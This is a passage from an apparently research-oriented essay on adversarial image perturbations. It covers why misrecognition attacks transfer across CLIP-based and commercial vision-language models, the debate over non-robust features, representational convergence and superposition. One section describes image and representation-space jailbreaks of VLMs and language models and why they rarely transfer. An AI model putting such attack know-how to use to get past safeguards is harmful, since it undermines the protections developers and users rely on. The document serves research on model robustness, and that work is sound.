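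They count everything inside the outline as human-identifiable, which would include a strange texture on the frog's skin that no person uses. The result therefore shows that classifiers are sensitive in the places where people look. This is some evidence for shared features, but it doesn't identify them.

Other checks make it unlikely that the frog shape is a by-product of one procedure. It remained visible, though less clearly, without the added noise. It also appeared with two attacks that use trial and error instead of gradients. For the same photograph, perturbations from different gradient-based algorithms had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 when they came from a single network, and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging over networks and noisy copies.

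Masking fits the example of the short-sighted mushroom picker fairly well. If a frog's eye differs from the skin around it by 0.30 in brightness, shifting each by 0.02 toward the other reduces the difference to 0.26. A person would hardly notice this, but the network may classify the frog as a chameleon. Both could be using the eye to recognize the frog, with the network far more sensitive to the eye's contrast. But networks usually classify slightly faded photographs correctly, so the exact pattern of the fading must matter as well. Fading the whole frog evenly by the same amount would show how much the pattern matters.

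### Buildings that CLIP reads as cheese

A newer paper, *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), complicates the link between what people see in a perturbation and how a model interprets it. Using up to 64 CLIP encoders and a budget of 12/255, the researchers computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a model when added to almost any picture. The attack was untargeted, so it was not designed to produce a particular image.

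The patterns nevertheless resembled buildings, with scraps of nonsensical text. They became clearer and transferred better as Huang and colleagues drew on more encoders. In the classification tests, average success on encoders outside the search rose from 69.2% with 16 candidate encoders to 75.6% with 64.

But the encoders associated the patterns with various unrelated concepts, including objects related to cheese, rather than with buildings. The patterns also reflected the training data. For example, patterns from encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures looked like such pictures.

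This is the best evidence in this group of studies for something alien in the encoders' concepts. People and encoders both respond to the pattern but assign it to different things, so a shape that a person can see in a perturbation doesn't necessarily have the same meaning for the model. The evidence isn't decisive, because the patterns are far from ordinary photographs, and an encoder forced to choose a concept for a strange input may choose almost arbitrarily. Menn and colleagues found in 2022 that classifiers assign even pure noise mostly to a single class. VGG-16 labeled 98.9% of noise images as doormats, and another network labeled 99.3% of them as chain mail.

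### Three explanations of the structure

The perturbations may have visible structure because different models use some of the same features as people do, so an attack that has to work on many models must alter those features. The object-shaped averages and their effect on unseen networks support this explanation for the features of the source. For the features of the target, the support consists of O-Attack's three pairs and the cat and hen examples. The cheese-like buildings are evidence against extending the explanation to every shape that a person can make out.

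The structure could also be a faint copy of the target. Mixing 6% of any target photograph into any source changes no pixel value by more than about 15 out of 255, which is within the usual budget of 16/255. People might well notice something at that strength. In the human trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at detecting weak perturbations but much better at detecting those at 8/255.

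But a large budget can't be the whole explanation. All the attacks that Nie and colleagues compared at 16/255 had the same room for a copy of the target, yet their success rates ranged from almost zero to over 80%. Smaller budgets can also be enough for an attacker who has the model's weights. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) counted an attack as a complete replacement only if the model named the target, said that it was present and said that the source was not. They achieved this for 38% of images at 4/255, where a plain double exposure could contain less than 2% of the target, and for 35.9% of videos at 1/255. An attacker with the weights evidently doesn't need a visible copy to make a model report the target, though a copy may still help the perturbation transfer to other models.

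The third possibility is that averaging and cropping create the structure. Averaging can't produce a frog from independent noise, so whatever survives must recur across networks. But all 270 networks received the same photograph, and networks generally detect edges in their early layers, so their gradients may follow the frog's outline regardless of which features decide the label. Repeating the procedure with untrained networks would show how much of the frog comes from this effect. For M-Attack and O-Attack, cropping probably helps make the patterns coarse enough for people to see, but it doesn't explain why they would resemble the target.

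The shared-features explanation seems the strongest for masking, but there is too little evidence on target contours to choose among the three explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by showing people two sets of isolated perturbations with the same budget, overall strength and success rate on unseen models. One set would come from an attack like O-Attack, and the other from a search that also penalizes any resemblance to the target's outlines. People who had seen neither photograph would try to pick the target from a list of, say, twenty.

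If models and people rely on the same features, the second set should be very hard to make, because removing the recognizable shapes would also remove the transfer. If researchers can make it and recognition falls to chance, the transfer did not depend on those shapes. Researchers could test the faint-copy explanation with a plain double exposure of the same strength, which should mislead the models about as well as the optimized perturbation if the explanation is right. To test the effect of processing, they could vary the number of networks and crops while holding transfer constant, and see whether recognition changes.

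Researchers would have to isolate the perturbations carefully. Image formats clip values below black and above white, so a perturbation can only darken the white parts of the original photograph and lighten the black parts. Menn and colleagues point out that this alone makes an inverted perturbation look more like the original photograph, so they left their own perturbations unclipped.

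## Why misrecognition transfers between models and other image attacks often do not

The altered ostrich image fooled models that were not used to make it. Image jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, have mostly failed to transfer in this way. In the largest test so far, images that jailbroke one VLM had little or no effect on others. This difference suggests that the models have some properties in common but not others, and it helps to identify which ones they share.

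### Image jailbreaks that work on one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, and images made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight. The images had almost no effect on other VLMs, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model as the ones they were made for.

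These attacks transferred only between near-copies, and then only partially. Four of the VLMs had identical starting weights and overlapping training data. An image made for one raised a harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its original target. There was no transfer to an otherwise identical VLM that had an extra first stage of training, which adjusted only the projection, the small network between the vision encoder and the language model.

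Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable image jailbreaks may still exist. That caution seems right, because misrecognition attacks also mostly failed on commercial models until researchers found better ways to search for them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there are so many ways for an image to jailbreak one model that a search rarely finds one that works on others. This can't be the whole explanation, because misrecognition attacks can change just as many pixels.

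### Two networks with the same function

A year later, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation. They call an attack data-space if it changes the input, such as pixels or words, and representation-space if it changes the vectors inside the network. Networks with similar training compute similar functions from input to output, so data-space attacks can transfer. But two networks can compute the same function and still arrange their internal vectors differently, and then the same change to those vectors won't have the same effect on both.

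Suppose a network turns an image into two internal numbers and labels it "ostrich" if the first is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. An ostrich photograph gives (3, 1), so the label is "ostrich". A second network computes the same two numbers but rotates them by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and applies the same rule to the second number instead of the first. The photograph now gives (−1, 3), which is also labeled "ostrich", and the two networks give the same label for every other image too.

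A representation-space attack on the first network subtracts 4 from the first number in its vector, which changes the vector to (−1, 1) and the answer to "elephant". The same subtraction in the second network gives (−5, 3), and that network still answers "ostrich". If a data-space attack instead changes the pixels so that the first network computes (−1, 1), the second computes (−1, −1), and both answer "elephant".

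In general, let $\phi(x)$ be the first network's internal vector for an image $x$, and let its output be $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second network uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$ instead, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the outputs are identical for any image. Adding $\delta$ to the internal vector changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network keeps on average this fraction of its strength on the second:

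$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the remainder pushes in the wrong direction.

The argument is better at explaining why internal attacks fail to transfer than why pixel attacks succeed. It assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including altered ones. Real networks agree on ordinary photographs, but we still need to explain why they would also agree on altered ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

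### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, each about 95% accurate. Perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on the other copies as on the one they were made for. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer, but occasionally succeeded at the first layer, where the copies had perhaps diverged least. The experiments capped the size of the changes at values from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest cap is about four times the usual limit of 16/255, so some of the pixel changes may have been plainly visible.

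They compared eight language models in three groups, grouped by vector size. Jailbreaks built directly from internal vectors, without words, rarely worked on another model in the group. These jailbreaks did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in some additional training. Any two of these versions computed similar vectors for the same text, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

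CKA, the similarity measure that Nie and colleagues used to compare encoder layers, was much less informative. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, but a rotation is enough to defeat a representation-space attack. CKA may be more useful for pixel attacks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) used CKA scores to predict transfer between image classifiers and reports over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied considerably between subsets of the data.

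In the VLM tests, Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks using two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were often higher when the language model was from the same family. Attacks also transferred between VLMs when they targeted the vectors that enter the language model, skipping the encoder and the projection. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the projections differ too much for image jailbreaks to transfer, and that images affect these VLMs more like direct changes to their internal vectors than like ordinary data.

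That can't be true of all image attacks, because the altered ostrich also passes through an encoder and a projection, and other models still misrecognize it. Gupta and colleagues note in an appendix that other groups' image attacks on VLMs have transferred, but with narrower aims, such as one particular target or generally toxic output. They leave open which difference matters. Their experiments also cover only VLMs with a separate encoder and projection, and they believe most of the largest commercial models instead process images and text together from the start.

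One plausible explanation is that training teaches every VLM to say "elephant" when shown a photograph of one, whatever vectors the model uses internally. If an altered photograph of an ostrich has the embedding of an elephant, each model's projection will map it to wherever that model represents elephants. But no ordinary photograph means "comply with harmful requests", so training doesn't make the models agree on which images would have that effect. A jailbreak may therefore have to exploit something peculiar to one model.

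This doesn't explain why different encoders give the altered ostrich an elephant-like embedding. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer of misrecognition to "low-level perceptual representations shared across architectures". Their attacks confirm the transfer but don't test this explanation. "Low-level" is also doubtful, because the attacks on VLMs in this literature mostly match embeddings from an encoder's late layers.

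### What transfer adds to the convergence hypothesis

Encoders might respond alike because training drives all good models toward the same representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) set out this representational convergence hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing the data remain good enough, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

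Huh and colleagues mainly measure whether two models give each item the same nearest neighbors. If two models each list the ten photographs closest to an ostrich picture, and four appear on both lists, the score for that picture is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike by this measure. Huh and colleagues also compared how vision models represent pictures with how language models represent the captions. These models became more alike as they improved, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers leave open whether that score reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

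By chance, unrelated models would score much lower, about 0.01 with ten neighbors and 1,001 items, according to a formula from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They mainly found that other similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this by shuffling which items belonged together and measuring how much similarity remained, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbors, but no longer on how far apart they were.

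This also weakens the CKA evidence in the O-Attack paper, which compared encoder layers on 1,000 photographs. With that many images, two layers that each had 1,000 features of independent random noise would score about 0.5. Real features are correlated, so the score is probably inflated by less.

All these scores were measured on ordinary pictures and texts. Transfer adds evidence about altered images, which the models' training presumably didn't cover. When a perturbation made on CLIP to match an elephant also leads a commercial model to describe one, the two models must respond alike to a pattern that neither learned as an example of an elephant. That is better evidence of shared structure than agreement about ordinary photographs.

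But this shared error is awkward for the claim that the models are converging on reality, because the altered picture still shows an ostrich. If widely separated models make the same error, part of what they share must come from something other than reality, perhaps from regularities in the photographs people post online. Huh and colleagues could reply that convergence is incomplete and that shared errors will fade as models improve. Current models are still vulnerable, which doesn't refute that reply but gives it little support so far.

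### Whether the encoders have common ancestors

A more mundane explanation is that commercial models may use encoders descended from CLIP or trained on much the same captioned photographs. Their developers mostly don't disclose this. Among open models, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA as using a CLIP encoder, while InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use InternViT and MoonViT. But encoders with different names can still be related. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, started MoonViT from the weights of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP.

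Ancestry would explain why the attack that Shahgir and colleagues tested worked better on open models than on commercial ones, if the open models are more closely related to the surrogates. The satellite-like patterns of Huang and colleagues suggest that training data matter too. But a common encoder isn't enough for every attack to transfer, since the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder.

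Some transfer is also possible without close ancestry. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports an attack on CLIP that was improved by gradients from five ImageNet classifiers, which were trained on different data and by a different method from CLIP. These gradients only guided a search that also queried CLIP itself, so the result shows that the networks share some weak directions but doesn't show that a finished perturbation would transfer. A direct test of ancestry would compare misrecognition rates on two VLMs built in the same way, one with a CLIP encoder and one with an encoder trained from scratch on unrelated photographs.

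### How much depends on architecture

Networks might also share weaknesses because they have the same design. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that attacks between two closely related classifiers succeeded more than 90% of the time, nearly twice as often as attacks from classifiers with other designs.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) carried out a much larger comparison in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, with 69 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They perturbed pictures by up to 8/255 to cause any error in one network, then tested the pictures on another. They report the logarithm of the percentage that fooled the second network, and converting their averages back gives these typical rates:

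| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as the type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over the 69 networks) | 15% | 15% |

ResNet-50 scans a picture with small filters, while ViT-S, like many CLIP encoders, is a transformer that works on square patches. Architecture clearly affects transfer, but changing only the training method removes more than half of it, so two models with the same architecture may not have the same weaknesses.

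The 15% also comes from a simple attack on one network at a time. Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations fooled unseen networks much more often than single-network perturbations did, so searching across many designs can evidently find weaknesses that searching on one misses. But all these classifiers learned from ImageNet, so their shared training data could explain the result.

Transfer therefore seems to depend on both data and design, though the effect of neither has been cleanly separated from a more general convergence between models. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer suggests that much of a VLM's internal layout is specific to that model, as we would expect on the artifact reading. Misrecognition transfers too widely to depend entirely on features specific to one model, but shared quirks of design and training could still explain much of it.

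### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

If twenty mushroom pickers had all learned from one guidebook to identify mushrooms by their gills, dyed gills would fool all twenty, but not someone who goes by smell. Similarly, the models that labeled the altered image of an ostrich as an elephant may share a method that people don't use.

Huh and colleagues do cite evidence that models agree with people. For example, the distances between colors in the representations of language models trained only on text resemble human judgments of how similar the colors look. But this evidence again concerns ordinary inputs, on which people and models could agree for different reasons. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people and may favor designs that do. The similarity could then partly reflect this preference, even if other ways of representing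 the world work just as well.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a model receives a photograph of an elephant, and also when it receives certain altered photographs of ostriches. The state might represent elephants and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "elephant or anything with this pattern" and be correct both times. The paper argues that similarity measures like those behind the convergence hypothesis can't settle such questions. Transfer can't settle this one either, because two models could share either kind of state, and the same perturbation would work on both models in either case.

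## Training a network on wrongly labeled adversarial images

A pattern can fool many models and still be useless for recognizing ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is true of adversarial perturbations. They trained networks on perturbed pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, and the networks still learned to classify ordinary pictures fairly well. This result remains the strongest classic evidence for the alien-features reading.

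### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

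$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can push the second average below zero.

Suppose ostriches have the label +1, elephants have −1, and a network adds up two features. Neck length has a usefulness of 0.8, and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1. A fine feather texture has a usefulness of 0.5, and the attacker can lower it by 2. On ordinary photographs, the features favor the right answer by 1.3 on average. Under attack, they contribute 0.7 and −1.5, which favors the wrong answer by 0.8. Standard training rewards only accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't penalize the network for using the texture.

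A clue can be reliable yet easy to reverse, because its reliability depends on its size relative to its natural variation, while the change an attacker needs to make depends only on its size. For example, suppose a texture measurement averages 0.1 for ostriches and −0.1 for elephants, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its sign is almost never wrong. A shape measurement that averages 1 for ostriches and −1 for elephants, with a standard deviation of 1, has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If the two measurements vary independently and each follows a bell curve, the most accurate classifier gives texture 250 times the weight of shape. Changing the texture measurement by little more than 0.1 then reverses the more reliable clue. Ilyas and colleagues prove general results about this kind of mismatch, using two bell-shaped clouds of data.

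However, the definition of a non-robust feature is very broad. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from Ilyas and his colleagues, and two of the comments discuss this problem. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) describes features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. For example, a function that measures neck length but also reacts to irrelevant speckle could count as useful and non-robust, although only the neck measurement makes it useful. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all the real data.

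The short-sighted mushroom picker has a feature of this mixed kind, because she identifies mushrooms by their gills but has a flawed way of detecting them. Finding "non-robust features" in the formal sense therefore wouldn't favor the alien-features reading over the artifact reading. Support for the alien-features reading has to come from the experiments.

### Removing the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as birds, cats and trucks. In their first experiment, they tried to build a training set with only robust features.

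They began by training a network adversarially and took its last internal layer, $g$, as the list of features it used. For each training picture $x$, say of a cat, they picked another training picture at random and altered its pixels to minimize

$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The robust network's internal vector for the result, $x_r$, was close to its vector for the cat. The starting picture was random, so anything in it that this network ignored had no systematic relation to the label "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the internal layer of an ordinary network.

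All the networks faced the original test pictures, both unaltered and under attack:

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The attack sizes are Euclidean norms. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a norm of 0.5 means a typical change of about 2.3 out of 255 per value.

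Ordinary training on the robust set raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data must contribute to the vulnerability. The pictures in the control set mostly resembled the random pictures they were made from, so a person would have thought their labels wrong. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary pictures correctly.

The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the group behind M-Attack) rebuilt such sets and attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy was only 12.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, which allows larger changes than Ilyas and colleagues did, with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.87. At a norm of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the original 21.9%. The first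 experiment's modest result therefore seems to hold up, but filtering the data isn't a substitute for adversarial training.

### Labeling each picture with the attack's target

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a target class for each training picture, and perturbed the picture so that the network would assign it to that class. The Euclidean norm of the change was at most 0.5. They labeled each perturbed picture with the target class, trained a new network from scratch on the relabeled pictures, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

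In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". The new network in this second version had to learn the label "cat" entirely from pictures of birds with a small perturbation.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
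| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The results on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, are harder to interpret. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it includes, so a network that labeled every picture "dog" could score about 58% if the test pictures have the same proportions.

In the next-class version, learning from the visible content and learning from the perturbation lead to different answers on ordinary pictures. A network that had learned from what people see would call an ordinary cat a deer. On CIFAR-10, the network gave such shifted answers for 16.2% of test pictures and correct answers for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 65.5% shifted answers and 5.8% correct ones.

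This also addresses Goh's mixed features, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses*. If the attack had only changed the useless speckle, the neck would still have indicated the original class. The new network would then have learned to link ostrich necks with the wrong label and failed on ordinary pictures. So at least some perturbations must contain a useful signal of their own.

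The result from the random version is harder to interpret. In another of the Distill comments, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) points out that a perturbation can also carry a faint trace of robust features, and with random labels nothing outweighs that trace. He trained a classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear model. After training on the random version, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so robust features could account for a fair part of the 63.3%. After training on the next-class version, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%, though a test with ten linear features could miss more complicated traces.

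### Perturbations that carry no lesson

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the next-class pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by perturbations from the original network. We would expect this if perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features.

Nakkiran approached this from the other side by constructing perturbations that shouldn't transfer. He used one network $f$ as the victim and ten others, $f_i$, as a check. His search minimized

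$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

where $L$ is the error of a network relative to the given label. The first term pushes the victim toward the target class, while the second keeps the other ten on the true class $y$. The perturbations fooled the victim about 99% of the time but hardly affected newly trained networks. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with them:

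| Perturbation | Fools a new network | Correct answers after training | Shifted answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his perturbations learned to call cats deer, as a person would if taught from the same mislabeled pictures. So some adversarial images exploit only the quirks of one network, which fits the artifact reading. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that removing such bugs won't eliminate adversarial images, because useful non-robust features exist as well.

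With standard perturbations at a budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's network gave shifted answers more often than correct ones, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. His budgets were larger and his network was smaller than theirs. Whether a network learns more from the perturbation or from the visible animal evidently depends on such details.

He also gives an example in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black squares from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the examples wrongly labeled. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A network was also robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture.

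The altered ostrich transfers to many models, which suggests it is more like the standard perturbations than Nakkiran's. This somewhat supports the alien-features reading, but the evidence linking transfer to useful features comes from small classifiers trained on the same few classes.

### Copying another network's mistakes

The target labels worked only because a network trained on correct labels had guided the perturbations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the experiment is a special case of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

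Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. He had it label the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. None of these pictures had been perturbed. A new network trained only on them and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test pictures. He also used a network that recognized handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the clothes with these labels then recognized 91% of real digits.

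Engstrom and colleagues reply that such copying works by transferring features. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the second can learn that green suggests frogs, which is useful. They add that Nakkiran's perturbed pictures also had labels that matched a trained network's predictions, yet a network trained on those pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary ones.

Wallace's result makes the experiment somewhat less surprising without refuting it, because it shows that a network can learn right answers from wrong labels without any invisible pattern. The next-class version is informative because relying on the visible animal would consistently give the wrong answer, so the useful information had to come from the perturbation.

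Engstrom and colleagues also discuss evidence that doesn't depend on copying. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify from only the high-frequency part of the training pictures, which is very fine detail that looks meaningless to people.

### Whether the patterns help other kinds of learner

All these networks learned to predict labels. Li and colleagues reason that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in another way, so they tried three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of one picture, masked modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

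Li and colleagues trained encoders on non-robust pictures like those in the control set of Ilyas and colleagues, then fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the classifier was 43% as accurate on ordinary pictures as when the encoder had trained on the originals. Training on the robust set gave 79%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust pictures preserved 65% of the accuracy when the encoder trained with labels but only 14% with diffusion training. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective and not "real" features.

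That conclusion is too strong, because the low scores may reflect how faint the pattern in each picture is more than whether it is real. Pictures in the non-robust set mostly show an unrelated scene, with the pattern added on top. An encoder that learns to fill in hidden patches gains almost nothing from such a faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label well.

In another test, more relevant to vision-language models, Li and colleagues made non-robust pictures from a contrastive encoder instead of a classifier trained with labels. Contrastive networks trained on these pictures reached 60.0%, compared with 18.7% for networks trained with labels. Contrastive learning seems to have fragile patterns of its own. CLIP also learns contrastively, from images and captions, so CLIP and similar models could share patterns that networks trained in other ways lack. This would fit Hwang and colleagues'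 finding that changing the training method removes more than half of the transfer between classifiers.

The separation isn't complete, though. A standard attack on the contrastive objective lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed an image's embedding away from the original's, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. The attacks on vision-language models also target embeddings directly.

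### Patterns like lens flare

The debate so far has treated the patterns as either real features or bugs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that they could be artifacts, which he defines as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. One of his examples is lens flare. The glowing disc in the photograph was not in the scene, but a viewer can use it to work out roughly where the sun was.

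Buckner also uses a mathematical case, the Gibbs phenomenon. When smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, their sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't eliminate it. The overshoot gives a false value for the signal but reliably marks where the jump is. Someone could use it to tell when a heart beats, but it would mislead them about the voltage.

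A network might similarly turn the feathers of an ostrich into an internal pattern that nearly always accompanies ostriches but corresponds to nothing on the bird. A second network that processes images in a similar way could learn from that pattern and classify new photographs well. The accuracies in the relabeling experiments would then be genuine, even though the pattern would reflect the networks' processing more than the ostriches themselves.

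Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artifacts. Some birds see real colors in plumage that people can't, and networks could likewise be detecting real properties that people miss. He suggests applying many different methods to the same data, since a pattern that turns up under all of them is less likely to be an artifact of one. The results of Li and colleagues amount to a test of this kind. They tend to support the view that the features are artifacts, though the worry about faint patterns still applies.

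### Prediction and concepts

The relabeling experiment shows that standard adversarial perturbations can carry information about a class that also applies to new, unaltered pictures. A network can learn this information even when the visible content of its training images shows a different class. At least for small classifiers, then, adversarial perturbations are not always meaningless noise.

The experiment doesn't establish how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns. Patterns that are sufficient for 43.7% accuracy may not be the main thing a network uses when necks and legs are also available and indicate the same label. The experiment also doesn't establish that the patterns are alien. Ilyas and colleagues infer this from how small and noise-like the perturbations are, and report no test with people. The averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues looked like negatives of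 the object, so part of the useful signal could be something people also use, but too faint for them to notice. Interference between features stored in the same few dimensions could make a network unusually sensitive to such faint signals.

The experiments are also small by current standards, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated them on a model of CLIP's size. The nearest evidence comes from training CLIP models to resist perturbations. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) did this from the start of training and reports that the resulting model, ΔCLIP, kept CLIP's ability to classify pictures in categories it wasn't specifically trained on. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that such training can improve how well CLIP embeddings capture visual similarity on unperturbed pictures. By contrast, the network that Ilyas and colleagues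 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 lost about four percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed pictures. Perhaps large models can do without fragile patterns more easily than small ones can, but a standard CLIP model may still use fragile patterns it doesn't need.

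## Toy networks that pack many features into few dimensions

A network could be sensitive to faint patterns even if it used only features that people recognize. The most explicit account of how starts from the limited number of dimensions in each layer. One common CLIP encoder represents each patch of a picture with 768 numbers, but photographs contain far more than 768 kinds of thing. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

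Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks. The input $x$ is a list of made-up features, each of which is either absent (zero) or has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. To recover a feature's value, the network multiplies $h$ by that feature's direction and adds a bias from $b$. ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

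When the network had two dimensions for five features and every feature was present in every input, it stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the others. When most features were absent from any given input, it stored all five. Overlap causes little error then, because two overlapping features are rarely present together and a negative bias can remove weak false signals.

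### A thousand small shifts

Without superposition, the readout of the first feature weights the inputs by $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, the weights are more like $(1, \varepsilon, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon, \dots)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small overlap, not a perturbation budget. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attacker can use all these small weights at once.

Suppose a network has a readout for elephant trunks, and 1,000 other features each overlap it by 0.1. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the readout moves by

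$$1000\times 0.1\times 0.01 = 1$$

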